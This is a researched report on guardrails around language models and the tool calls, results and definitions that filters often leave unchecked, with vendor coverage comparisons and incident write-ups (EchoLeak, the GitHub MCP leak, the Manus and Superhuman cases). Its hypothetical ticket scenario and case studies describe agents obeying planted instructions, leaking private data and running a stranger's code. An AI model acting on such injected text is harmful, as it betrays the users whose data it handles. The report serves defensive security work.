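# Filters on the inputs and outputs of language models, and the unfiltered links between models and their tools

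## What do input and output filters check, and what changes when a model uses tools?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Companies that build applications on these models often put filters around them, for instance to keep users from extracting dangerous instructions or to keep personal data out of the replies. A filter reads a piece of content and passes, blocks or rewrites it. Vendors sell filters, singly or in configured sets, as "guardrails".

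Filters developed around chat, where text enters as the user's message and leaves as the model's reply. Many newer applications let the model search the web, open files or send email before it replies, so a good deal of text moves between the model and its tools without passing through the input or output filter.

### The chat case

In a plain chat application, an input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's reply. The input filter can block a request before the model does any computation, but it has to predict from the request what the answer would contain. The output filter can check the actual answer, but may do so only after the user has seen part of it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, describe both filters in Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search chatbot. Bing Chat ended the session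 when a user typed a jailbreak (text meant to get a model past its restrictions), and it erased a forbidden answer from the screen while the model was still generating it.

Some developers have since merged the two checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. The production version first runs a check that uses little compute and reserves a more compute-intensive one for a second stage.

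Whatever its position, a filter works in one of three ways, or in some mixture of them.

A rule applies a fixed test, such as a pattern that matches card numbers, a list of banned phrases or a list of permitted addresses. Rules are fast and predictable, but they are weak against rewording. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises being wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker has infinitely many ways to rephrase.

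A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort content into categories, usually with a score. The operator picks the score at which the filter blocks content. In the guardrails for Microsoft's Foundry platform, for example, a control for violent content can flag everything from low severity upwards, or only the most severe material.

The remaining kind is a general language model acting as judge. The developer gives it a written policy and the content, and it returns a verdict. A judge can apply a policy for which nobody has collected training examples, but each check requires another model run. It is also vulnerable to the kind of text it is meant to catch. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can defeat both trained and prompted detectors, and that a detector's failures may correlate with those of the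 model it guards, so a phrasing that works against one may well work against the other.

Every filter misses some harmful content and flags some harmless content. When a classifier has an adjustable threshold, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the forerunner of the system above, tested a carefully tuned pair of filters on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would be about 19 conversations, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

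When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless messages than attacks. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks one harmless message in 200, and one message in 10,000 is an attack. In a million messages, it stops 95 attacks, misses 5, and blocks about 5,000 harmless messages. These numbers are invented, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. This is why operators don't use the strictest setting for every filter.

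### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and read their results before it answers. According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, agents use tools both to gather context and to take actions. For example, a company's support agent might have tools to read tickets, look up customer records and send email. The first two gather context, while the third takes an action that can't be undone.

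The model itself runs nothing. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it emits a structured request, and other software carries out the operation. That software is the harness, the ordinary code around the model that passes messages, runs tools and keeps the history. One task goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's message together with the tool definitions, meaning the name, description and argument format of each tool.
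2. The model runs once (one "model turn") and yields either text or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool.
4. The harness sends the model a new request, which holds the earlier messages, the call and the tool result.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model yields text without a call. That text is the final answer.

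When a member of staff asks the support agent to summarise ticket 4821, the first model turn needs to contain nothing written for a human reader. It can consist of this alone:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "read_ticket",
  "input": { "ticket_id": "4821" }
}
```

The harness fetches the ticket and hands back:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_01",
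  "content": "Subject: Charged twice in May. I paid my invoice on the 3rd and ..."
}
```

The layout follows Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*; OpenAI's *Function calling* uses other field names for the same parts. It matters for filters that, in Anthropic's format, the tool result is sent in a message whose role is "user", although no user wrote it.

Content therefore crosses into or out of the model at more places than the two ends.

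| Crossing | What it carries | Who can shape the text |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The request | The user |
| Tool definition | Name, description and argument format | The developer, or an outside supplier of the tool |
| Tool call | A tool's name and its arguments | The model, under the influence of everything it has read |
| Tool result | A ticket, a record, a web page, an error message | Whoever wrote the ticket, record or page |
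| Stored history | Earlier messages, saved notes | Anyone whose text entered before |
| Message between agents | A task or a report handed on | Another model, and whoever influenced it |
| Final answer | Text for the user | The model |

The links between a model and its tools consist of tool definitions, calls and results. The model reads definitions as text, though developers tend to think of them as configuration. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, where developers also put standing instructions. OpenAI's tool search feature lets the model load more definitions during a task, after an input filter has checked the user's request. Some definitions come from outside the company through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside data and tools.

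Stored history is an easily overlooked route for attacks. The harness sends the earlier messages again on every round, so the model sees a passage that entered once at each later turn. Some applications also keep notes across sessions. Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on GPT-4 with a small memory store, and planted text led it to save part of the attack there. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until a user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then followed the planted instruction again, a harmless one to talk like a pirate. In another of their mock-ups, an email assistant passed the planted text on in messages that other models might read. Both demonstrations used prepared content and were not connected to real systems, so they show that these routes exist but give little evidence of how often an attack along them would succeed.

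A filter written for chat may not receive the data that passes between a model and its tools, often because nobody has connected it to those links. Checking the user's message and the final answer covers a whole chat application, but in an agent it leaves the tool calls and their results unchecked. Products differ in how many of these links they can check, and a developer may have to turn those checks on.

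A filter that runs at the right moment can still miss content because of its format. *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes sample code with this limitation. Its function for incoming messages finds the newest message with the role "user" and checks the "text" field of each block inside. Tool results are stored in a different kind of block, so the function would skip them. Two more functions cover the tool boundary, the point in the harness just before a tool runs and just after it returns. The one for tool calls checks each argument separately and skips any that isn't a plain string, such as a list of email recipients. These gaps aren't careless for sample code, and a developer who notices them can close them in a few lines.

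Whose computer runs the tool also affects what an application can filter. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers and feeds the output straight back to the model, usually before the application receives anything. An application's own filter can inspect the search results afterwards but can't keep them from the model.

Adding a check at every link between a model and its tools also makes false alarms more likely. If each check wrongly blocks one harmless item in 200, and a task involves 20 checks whose errors are independent, about one harmless task in ten will trigger at least one false alarm.

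### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A prompt is the text a model receives, and prompt injection is an attack that exploits how developers assemble that text. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes it as untrusted text that enters an AI system with malicious contents meant to override the system's instructions. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a list of application risks that security teams commonly consult, defines it more broadly as any prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, including text that humans can't see but the model processes.

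In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, without interacting with the application. NIST separates the two by who mounts the attack, and notes that in the indirect case the user is often the victim. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The distinction is not always clear. Greshake and colleagues mention users who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into the chat, so that a third party's instructions pass through the input filter.

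*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) treats the prompt written by the system's designer as trusted and data from any outside source, including tool results, as untrusted. This distinction is more useful for deciding where to put a check because it sorts content by origin, regardless of who the attacker is.

Both forms work because a model receives instructions and data in one stream. NIST likens this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. David C agrees about the flaw but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because it suggests that the same fix would work. That objection seems right. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a user's input as an instruction, but a language model has no equivalent mechanism. It predicts the next token (a word or piece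 of a word) from all the text so far. It may have learned to separate instructions from data, but only as a tendency, which an attacker can try to overcome.

Indirect injection got around chat filters from the beginning. Greshake and colleagues report that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page.

### A support ticket with a second purpose

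Suppose ticket 4821 comes from somebody who wants another customer's details. The sender opens with a believable complaint about a double charge, and further down asks for the other customer's record to be mailed to an address outside the company. A staff member who hasn't read the ticket asks the support agent for a summary.

The input filter checks a request to summarise a ticket and lets it through. The model calls the ticket tool with only a ticket number as its argument, and the result contains both the complaint and the planted request. Models don't always follow planted text, but in this example the model does. It looks up the customer, and the record comes back as a second tool result. It then calls the email tool with the outside address and the record as arguments, and the harness sends the message. After that, the model writes an accurate summary of the billing complaint, which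 the output filter checks and lets through.

Both filters classified the text they received correctly, so a perfect classifier in either position would have returned the same verdicts. A stricter threshold would have too, unless it were strict enough to block ordinary summaries. The harm came through the first tool result and the arguments of the email call, which neither filter received.

A filter on the tool links would at least receive the relevant text, but it is less clear what it should look for. Customers often ask support desks to send a copy of an invoice to a new address, or their account details to an accountant, so nearly the same sentence can be a routine request in one ticket and attempted theft in another. The email call looks even less suspicious, since it contains only an address and a customer record, with no abusive language or forbidden topic. Judging the call requires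 knowing whose record it is, who controls the address and what the user asked for. The user's request is probably the most useful of these, because summarising a ticket doesn't require sending an email. A filter that checks each argument separately, as the AWS sample does, would receive the address and the record in separate checks and would never receive the user's request.

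## Which links between model and tools do guardrail products check?

In the ticket 4821 example, the first tool result contained the planted request and the email call contained the stolen record. Whether a guardrail product would have checked either one depends largely on where the product runs. Some guardrails attach to the request that an application sends to the model, others run as code in the harness, and a few are part of a platform that hosts the agent or its tools. Vendors document this, but the relevant sentence is often in a note or a troubleshooting entry.

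### Guardrails attached to the model request

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from several companies, has a common interface for conversations, the Converse API. A developer attaches a guardrail by adding its ID and version to the request. The guardrail can apply content filters, prompt attack detection, banned topics, word lists and filters for personal data. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, when an application uses tools, these filters evaluate the text of prompts and model responses, but not tool results, the descriptions and argument formats in tool definitions, or the arguments of tool calls. These limits apply to every type of filter, so a developer can't close the gap by choosing a different one.

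For ticket 4821, a Converse guardrail would therefore check the request for a summary and the finished summary, which are both harmless, and skip everything in between.

The guardrail's position doesn't prevent it from checking tool calls and results. The tool call comes back in the response to a Converse request, and the application sends the tool result in the next request, so both pass through the same interface as the text. AWS gives a different impression in the tutorial with the sample code discussed earlier. It says that guardrails cover what the model sees, and that tool data flows outside the model boundary, where guardrails can't reach it. But a tool result has to cross that boundary for the model to use it, and the guardrail, though in place at that point, doesn't check the field that contains the result.

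Developers can narrow the check further with a field named guardContent, which marks the parts of a message that the guardrail should assess. Marking only the newest message avoids rechecking old ones on every round. Developers can also add background text without the guardrail flagging it. But according to AWS, once any message contains a guardContent block, the guardrail evaluates only the marked blocks and skips everything else.

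Suppose the support application has no ticket tool and pastes the ticket into the user's message. The guardrail checks the ticket as long as nothing in the message is marked. If a developer later marks the staff member's question, perhaps to reduce false alarms, the guardrail stops checking the ticket.

Developers can see such a change by switching on the trace, a diagnostic record. In AWS's example, a message consists of an unmarked instruction and a marked request for a playlist, and the trace shows that the guardrail checked 39 of the 72 characters, leaving out the 33 in the instruction. A team could monitor this figure to notice when a guardrail starts checking less than they intended. The trace also contains detected personal data, unmasked, so AWS advises against logging the trace alongside ordinary responses.

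Further down the same page, however, AWS says that text outside a guardContent block may still be evaluated, depending on the filter. Its example marks two passages for contextual grounding (a check on whether a source supports the answer) and leaves a third unmarked. A word filter that blocks "background" would still find that word in the unmarked passage. AWS doesn't explain how this fits with its statement that the guardrail skips unmarked blocks entirely. The exception may apply only when the marks carry labels for the grounding check, as in the example, but that is a guess. It seems safest to assume that unmarked text goes unchecked, and to test the particular guardrail.

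Similarly, the table lists system prompts, which hold the developer's standing instructions, among the fields that guardrails evaluate, but the guardrail assesses a system prompt only if the developer marks it. Skipping it is usually harmless because the developer wrote the text. It matters more if an application inserts customer data or retrieved documents into the prompt.

NVIDIA's open-source library NeMo Guardrails has one engine that checks tool traffic, which shows that a guardrail in this position can do so. The default engine, LLMRails, mostly doesn't check it. Tool messages bypass the input checks, and NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that the library trusts tool results by default. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a tool returns a threatening phrase instead of a client ID. With input checks alone, the model repeats the phrase in its answer. With output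 checks as well, the library refuses to respond, so NVIDIA strongly recommends them. Output checks help when the harmful content ends up in the final answer, which it didn't in the ticket example.

The other engine, IORails, is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes two checks. A tool call must name a tool that the developer declared, with arguments that fit the declared format. A tool result must belong to an earlier call, name the same tool and have a valid structure. Both checks run locally without another model call, and they block the request if they can't parse something.

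IORails would block a call to an undeclared tool for deleting a database, or a tool result with no matching call. But it doesn't check the result for content safety, and it forwards tool definitions to the model unchanged. In the ticket example, the email tool is declared, its arguments are valid strings and the ticket is the result of a real call, so IORails lets both the email call and the ticket through. The library's text output checks wouldn't run on the email call, since they skip responses that contain only tool calls. A developer could declare a stricter format that accepts only addresses at the company's own domain. The argument check would then block the email, though it would be working more as a permission rule than as a filter.

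IORails recognizes each tool check only by its exact name in the configuration file. If a developer mistypes either name, the library falls back to the default engine, runs neither check, and only logs a warning. A separate setting turns the fallback into an error.

Companies can also enforce NeMo's checks at other points, such as an MCP gateway, a server between agents and their MCP tools. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes applying the checks to tool calls there.

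### Checks in the developer's own code

AWS's answer to the gap in Converse is to put further checks in the harness. The tutorial uses the Strands Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, which lets developers register hooks, meaning functions that the harness runs automatically at fixed points in the loop. AWS proposes three checkpoints:

- **Inbound data validation** runs before the model or any tool, and blocks the request if an incoming message violates the guardrail.
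- **Tool interaction supervision** runs just before each tool, and cancels the call if the guardrail flags an argument.
- **Outbound data validation** runs just after each tool, and replaces a flagged result with a short notice.

The "outbound" checkpoint, despite its name, inspects text on its way into the model, and it is the main defense against indirect injection. AWS assigns data from MCP servers and document retrieval to the inbound checkpoint, but according to the Strands Agents documentation, that checkpoint's hook runs before the agent loop starts, so it can't inspect a ticket that the agent fetches later. Strands has another hook that runs before every model call, but the tutorial doesn't use it.

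The sample code for the outbound checkpoint has two limitations. It collects only text blocks from the result, so data in other kinds of block goes through unchecked. It also submits the text to Bedrock as "output", which selects the guardrail's output policies. If a developer has set up prompt attack detection for inputs only, the guardrail would check the ticket for abuse and personal data but not for planted instructions. The developer can fix this second problem by changing one argument.

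AWS suggests varying the checks by tool. A web search brings in text from strangers, so its results need strict filtering, while a pattern or format check may be enough before a simple lookup.

The tutorial uses an older interface that requires a stored guardrail. In June 2026, AWS released InvokeGuardrailChecks, an API designed for agents, which it announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). The harness specifies which checks to run in each request and needs no stored guardrail. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* mentions calling the API before a tool runs and after a tool returns, among other points. The API checks for harmful content, personal data and prompt attacks, with jailbreaks, injection and attempts to extract the prompt as separate categories. It doesn't offer the banned topics and word lists that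 a stored guardrail can have.

InvokeGuardrailChecks returns scores between 0 and 1 but doesn't block anything. The harness has to compare the scores with a threshold and stop the call. If the developer forgets that step, suspicious tool calls are scored but still run.

The interface still uses a chat format. AWS's *Concepts* lists three roles for a message (system, user and assistant) and one content type, text. A developer has to submit a ticket or a set of arguments as plain text under one of those roles. No category covers whether a tool call fits the user's request, which was probably the most useful clue in the ticket example. The personal-data check might well flag the email containing the stolen record, but it would also flag many of the support desk's ordinary emails to customers.

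OpenAI's Agents SDK, a similar toolkit, has guardrails for input, output and tools. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Tool guardrails run only on the function tools to which a developer has attached them.

A reception agent might hand billing questions to a billing agent. If the billing agent has its own input guardrail, that guardrail never runs, because another agent comes first. OpenAI intends this, since it designed input guardrails for what users type. But a developer who tests the billing agent alone and then places it behind the reception agent loses the input check without changing the billing agent's code.

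Timing is another problem. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that an input guardrail runs in parallel with the model by default, which reduces the user's wait. If the guardrail rejects the input, a plain chat application has only wasted some computation on an answer it won't use, but a model with tools may already have called one.

Suppose the guardrail needs 900 milliseconds, and the model requests a refund after 600 (both numbers are invented). The refund tool starts immediately, so the customer may already have the money when the guardrail halts the run. Halting the run doesn't reverse the refund, but the application receives an error that the guardrail was triggered, which a developer could easily take to mean that nothing happened.

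This matters little for a tool that only looks up information, because the application can discard the result. For emails, payments and deletions, the developer should change one setting so that the guardrail finishes before the model starts. OpenAI recommends this when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high. Neither setting would have helped with ticket 4821, because the user's message was harmless.

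Tool guardrails suit that case better. They run before and after every use of the tool, and can allow the content, replace it with a message or stop the run. But they only work on function tools, which developers define in their own code. According to OpenAI's documentation for the TypeScript version of the SDK, as of March 2026, they do not cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files. Those built-in tools are among the most powerful that an agent can have. A separate feature can pause shell commands for human approval.

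OpenAI's general advice is to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. This seems right, since a check attached to a tool stays with it when the developer rearranges the agents.

### Checks run by the platform

Developers on Microsoft's Foundry platform don't have to write the hooks. Microsoft says a guardrail can check content at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. That covers more of the loop than most of the products here do without custom code. As of June 2026, however, guardrails for agents and the two tool points were in preview, meaning Microsoft had released them for testing ahead of full support. The agent guardrails applied only to agents developed in Foundry's Agent Service, not to agents built elsewhere and registered with Foundry.

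A Foundry guardrail consists of controls, each combining a risk, one or more intervention points and a response. Turning on violence detection for user input therefore doesn't turn it on for tool responses. In Microsoft's example, a model's guardrail checks input and output for violence at the High setting. An agent that uses the model has a guardrail that checks input and output at Low and has no violence controls for tools. The agent's guardrail fully overrides the model's, so Foundry scans the user's queries and the final answers at Low and doesn't scan tool calls or tool responses for violence.

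The override did not remove any violence controls from the tools, because the model's guardrail had none for tool traffic either. But an override could remove protection if the model's guardrail included controls for tools. Those controls have no effect on the model itself, but they should work for an agent that has no guardrail of its own and so inherits the model's. Assigning that agent a narrower guardrail would remove them.

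The severity settings are also easy to misread, because Microsoft's table labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive" even though Low catches more than High. In the example, the agent's checks on text are stricter than the model's, although the agent's tool traffic is not scanned.

Tools also have to support the checks. A mirror site's copy of Microsoft's documentation, dated April 2026, lists eight that do. Three are search tools (two for Bing and one for Azure AI Search), and two draw on company data in SharePoint and Fabric. The others are browser automation, Azure Functions and tools described in the OpenAPI format. For any other tool, a control at the tool points has no effect, even if the developer has configured it. The list doesn't include MCP servers, though Microsoft may have extended it since.

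Foundry's guided setup makes developers less likely to forget the tool points. It asks whether the agent calls external tools. If the agent does, Microsoft says the setup enables validation of tool responses. If the agent can take consequential actions such as sending email, the setup adds a "task adherence" control against misaligned or unintended actions. Of the checks described here, this control comes closest to testing whether an action fits the task, but it is also in preview.

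The default is different for hosted agents, which developers code and package themselves and Foundry runs. According to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, these agents run without a content safety guardrail if their definition omits the relevant setting. With the setting, the platform applies the guardrail to the agents' prompts and responses.

A developer can also call a Foundry model directly and write the loop around it. In that case, according to Microsoft, the guardrail by default checks the latest user message for harmful content, but looks for indirect attacks only in text the developer has wrapped in document tags. So the developer has to recognise the ticket as untrusted and tag it before the guardrail will search it for planted instructions.

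These checks also add a delay, which Microsoft estimates at 50 to 100 milliseconds for each intervention point. A task with ten tool calls passes each of the two tool points ten times, which would add one to two seconds if every pass takes that long.

Google Cloud's filter service, Model Armor, can also check tool traffic outside the application's code. Developers can use it on user prompts and model responses, as agentgateway's *Google Model Armor* describes for an open-source gateway. They can also apply it to the MCP servers through which Google and Google Cloud offer tools. Google Cloud says that Model Armor sanitizes the requests to run these tools and the responses they return. This includes error messages from failed tool runs, because whoever wrote a malicious tool can plant instructions in them. Checking these messages is useful because developers tend to think of errors as something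 to log, while the model processes them like any other result.

Model Armor does not check several other MCP messages, including the one in which a server lists its tools with their names and descriptions. It also does not check messages for resources, which are files and other data that a server offers for reading. Model Armor would therefore check an instruction in a tool result but not the same instruction in the tool's description.

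Administrators can turn on these checks through a floor setting, a minimum set of filters for a whole project, so each developer doesn't have to remember to do it. Google Cloud cautions that floor settings don't apply to MCP servers that Model Armor doesn't support, even if those servers are Google's own.

### Actions that never cross a tool link

Checking every tool call and result still doesn't cover everything an agent does. For example, if an agent uses a shell tool to run a script, the check covers the command, but the script may then open network connections or change files without making another tool call.

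*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures which of an agent's actions a runtime control is in a position to check. Runtime controls include guardrails, gateways and other software that checks an agent while it works. An action is "checked" if its channel crosses a point where the control makes decisions, and "prevented" if a mechanism outside the control's policy blocks it, such as a ban on direct network connections. If neither applies, the action is "bypassed". These categories depend only on the control's position, so a control that received every action and approved them all would have full coverage.

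Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, from an ordinary tool call over HTTP to a background process that keeps running after its tool has returned. Two language models helped compile the list by proposing and criticising candidates, so other paths may exist. The researchers then worked out which paths each of eight designs would check, starting from an agent with no control.

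A gateway in front of HTTP tool servers checks one of the 15 paths. Routing local tool servers through the gateway raises this to three, and blocking direct network access prevents one more path. The permission system inside a harness checks five. A control in the operating system's kernel, the core program that handles file and network operations for all others, could check 13, but it would receive only low-level events, such as a file being opened, without the tool or session that caused them. Five paths bypass every design outside the kernel, even a gateway combined with harness permissions.

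To test this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same 15 scripted actions under each design instead of letting a model choose the actions. The controls included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway and ActPlane, a research system, in the kernel. An independent kernel sensor recorded what happened.

A gateway and harness permissions together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included file writes, new processes, direct network connections and access to credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Judging by these separate runs, the two approaches together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions and missed one network message. In theory, a control in the kernel can check far more than ActPlane did, but it only checks the operations for which its developers have written hooks.

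These numbers aren't rates for real agents, because Toyoda and colleagues chose the mix of actions. Those actions covered only four of the 15 paths, and the conclusions about the other 11 come from analysis. The study didn't test whether the controls made correct decisions, and it classified Foundry and NeMo Guardrails from their documentation alone. Still, the distinction between a tool call and its consequences doesn't depend on the exact counts. It matters little for a support agent whose three tools read tickets, look up customers and send email, but for a coding agent with a shell, it could matter more than the choice of guardrail product.

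### Coverage by product

No product in the table below checks the content of a tool link by default. Tool definitions have the least coverage, and InvokeGuardrailChecks can check them only because it accepts any text the harness submits. Some products outside the table do more. For example, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can scan tool definitions, according to Toyoda and colleagues.

"By default" means that once an application has a guardrail, the check runs without settings for that particular crossing. "Optional" means that the developer has to add or enable the check, and "not described" means that the vendor's documentation contains no mention of a check there. The dates are those of the documentation. The rows for Foundry and Model Armor are based on documentation from June or earlier, so these products may now do more than the table shows. The table does not cover how accurately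 the checks detect attacks.

| Product | Documentation | User input | Tool definition | Tool call | Tool result | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock guardrail in Converse | November 2026 | By default | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | By default |
| Bedrock InvokeGuardrailChecks, scores only | June 2026 | Optional | Optional, as plain text | Optional, as plain text | Optional, as plain text | Optional |
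| Microsoft Foundry Agent Service | June 2026; supported tools April 2026 | By default; optional for hosted agents | Not described | Preview, supported tools only | Preview, supported tools only | By default; optional for hosted agents |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | March and November 2026 | Optional, first agent only | Not described | Optional, function tools only | Optional, function tools only | Optional, last agent only |
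| NeMo Guardrails, default engine | October 2026 | Optional | Not described | Not described for LangChain tools | Not checked by input rails | Optional |
| NeMo Guardrails, IORails engine | October 2026 | Optional | Not checked | Optional and experimental; name and format only | Optional and experimental; structure only | Optional |
| Google Model Armor with supported Google MCP servers | June 2026 | Optional | Not checked | Optional | Optional, including tool errors | Optional |

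## How has untrusted content got through the unfiltered links?

Ticket 4821 is a made-up example, but similar attacks have worked on products that companies and consumers use. Three well-documented cases are EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a leak through GitHub's MCP server, and an email that led the agent Manus to run a stranger's code. Security researchers carried out all three attacks, and they name no victims in their accounts.

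### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. It fetches whatever seems relevant and adds it to the prompt, so an email from outside can reach the model much as a tool result would. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal internal data this way by sending an employee a single email. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' report.

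The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request. They had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about something internal. Copilot then retrieved the email together with confidential material, and the model followed the instructions. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the researchers got the data out through the answer. The model put the confidential text in an image's web address, and the program displaying the answer automatically tried to load the image. This request sent the data to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything, so Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click".

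Microsoft had a check at each of these stages. A classifier searched incoming content for planted instructions, but it missed the attacker's because they read like a message to a colleague. An output filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it caught only links written in the most common way. The display program could load images only from approved domains. The attacker's server wasn't approved, but one of Microsoft's own services was, and that service would fetch outside addresses on request.

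The display program sent the request for the image after the model had finished. This request was not a tool call, so a filter on Copilot's tool calls would have had nothing to inspect.

Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers didn't have to do anything. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so when Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, "real-world" describes the product, not an attack on a customer. They report that Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link, along with embedded images, from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some contexts. Excluding those messages protects even against attacks worded in ways nobody has thought of yet, but Copilot's answers may then leave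 out emails the employee needs.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers considered EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) describes it as an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products. The method was not specific to Microsoft. In early 2026, Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reported a similar flaw in the email assistant Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email led the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other messages, some financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's online form.

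Superhuman also restricted where images could come from, but it allowed a Google domain that hosts forms as well as documents. A form there can store whatever a request contains. Approving a domain therefore means trusting every service on it, including ones the developer didn't consider. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and issued a fix.

### The GitHub MCP server

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and its MCP server lets an agent work with them on the user's behalf. Anyone can open an "issue", such as a bug report, in a public repository, so a stranger can write text that the agent will read.

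Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the attack on an account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers planted instructions in a public issue, then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues. The agent received the issues as a tool result, then called tools to read the private repositories and open a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public one. The pull request, which anyone on the internet could see, included the names of private projects, the account holder's salary and their plan to move to South America.

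Invariant does not describe a content filter on these tool links. The agent ran in Claude Desktop, which by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. A careful user might have wondered why a question about public issues required access to a private repository. But Invariant says, without giving a figure, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also presents checking and approving the agent's actions as a way to avoid the leak.

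The researchers found no bug in the server's code. The tools worked as intended, for an agent that had permission to use them. Invariant therefore argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone, and recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need. It also published a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule compares the repository named in each call with those named earlier, so it would have blocked the call to a private repository however the attacker had worded the issue. It would also block legitimate tasks that involve two repositories, and it wouldn't prevent damage within a single repository.

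Invariant sells the software that enforces this rule. The company says many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack, but it doesn't name the detectors or publish the results.

In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs to all of the server's tool calls in public repositories for exposed secrets. If the remote version of the server finds one, it blocks the call by default, though most users can override the block. GitHub uses "secrets" in its documentation to mean things like tokens, keys and credentials. A salary or a plan to emigrate is private but isn't a secret in this sense, so Invariant's pull request would probably have passed the scan.

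In December, GitHub (2025) described a default filter for text sent to the model. It strips unsafe HTML and removes text in code blocks that a human reader wouldn't see. This helps against hidden instructions, but an attacker can still use visible ones.

GitHub also introduced lockdown mode, which filters text by who wrote it. According to GitHub's page on the feature, in public repositories the server then shows the agent only issues, pull requests, comments and discussions from people with push access, meaning permission to change the code. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a hands-on test, describes the same push-access rule. Lockdown mode would have kept the planted issue away from Invariant's agent if the user had turned it on. It would also make an agent nearly useless for sorting bug reports from the public, since most of those come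 from people without push access.

A rule like this still has to look up people's permissions correctly. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes a flaw in servers that handle several users over the web, where lockdown mode used the first user's credentials for everyone's permission queries. Aikido, a security company, reports that incorrect authorization checks in versions up to 1.0.2 could let a malicious user bypass the filtering. Version 1.0.3 corrects those checks. Unlike a classifier's blind spots, these are ordinary programming errors that developers can fix once and test for.

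### The Manus email

Manus is an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account and run code on a server. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs tested how Manus handles hostile emails. In their first attempt, they hid a prompt in an email, but Manus identified it as malicious and reported it to the user.

The researchers concluded that Manus had started to follow the instructions, and that a security mechanism had interrupted it only because the action looked dangerous. They then tried emails with encoded content that neither a person nor a filter could easily read. With one unusual encoding, Manus ran the code inside the email, apparently while trying to decode the content for display. It warned the user only after the code had run.

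The untrusted text reached the model in a tool result and left it as code for Manus to execute. The code was a harmless test statement, so Salt Labs showed that a stranger's email could cause code to run in Manus's server environment, but not how much damage an attacker could have done from there. Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. TechRadar doesn't explain what changed.

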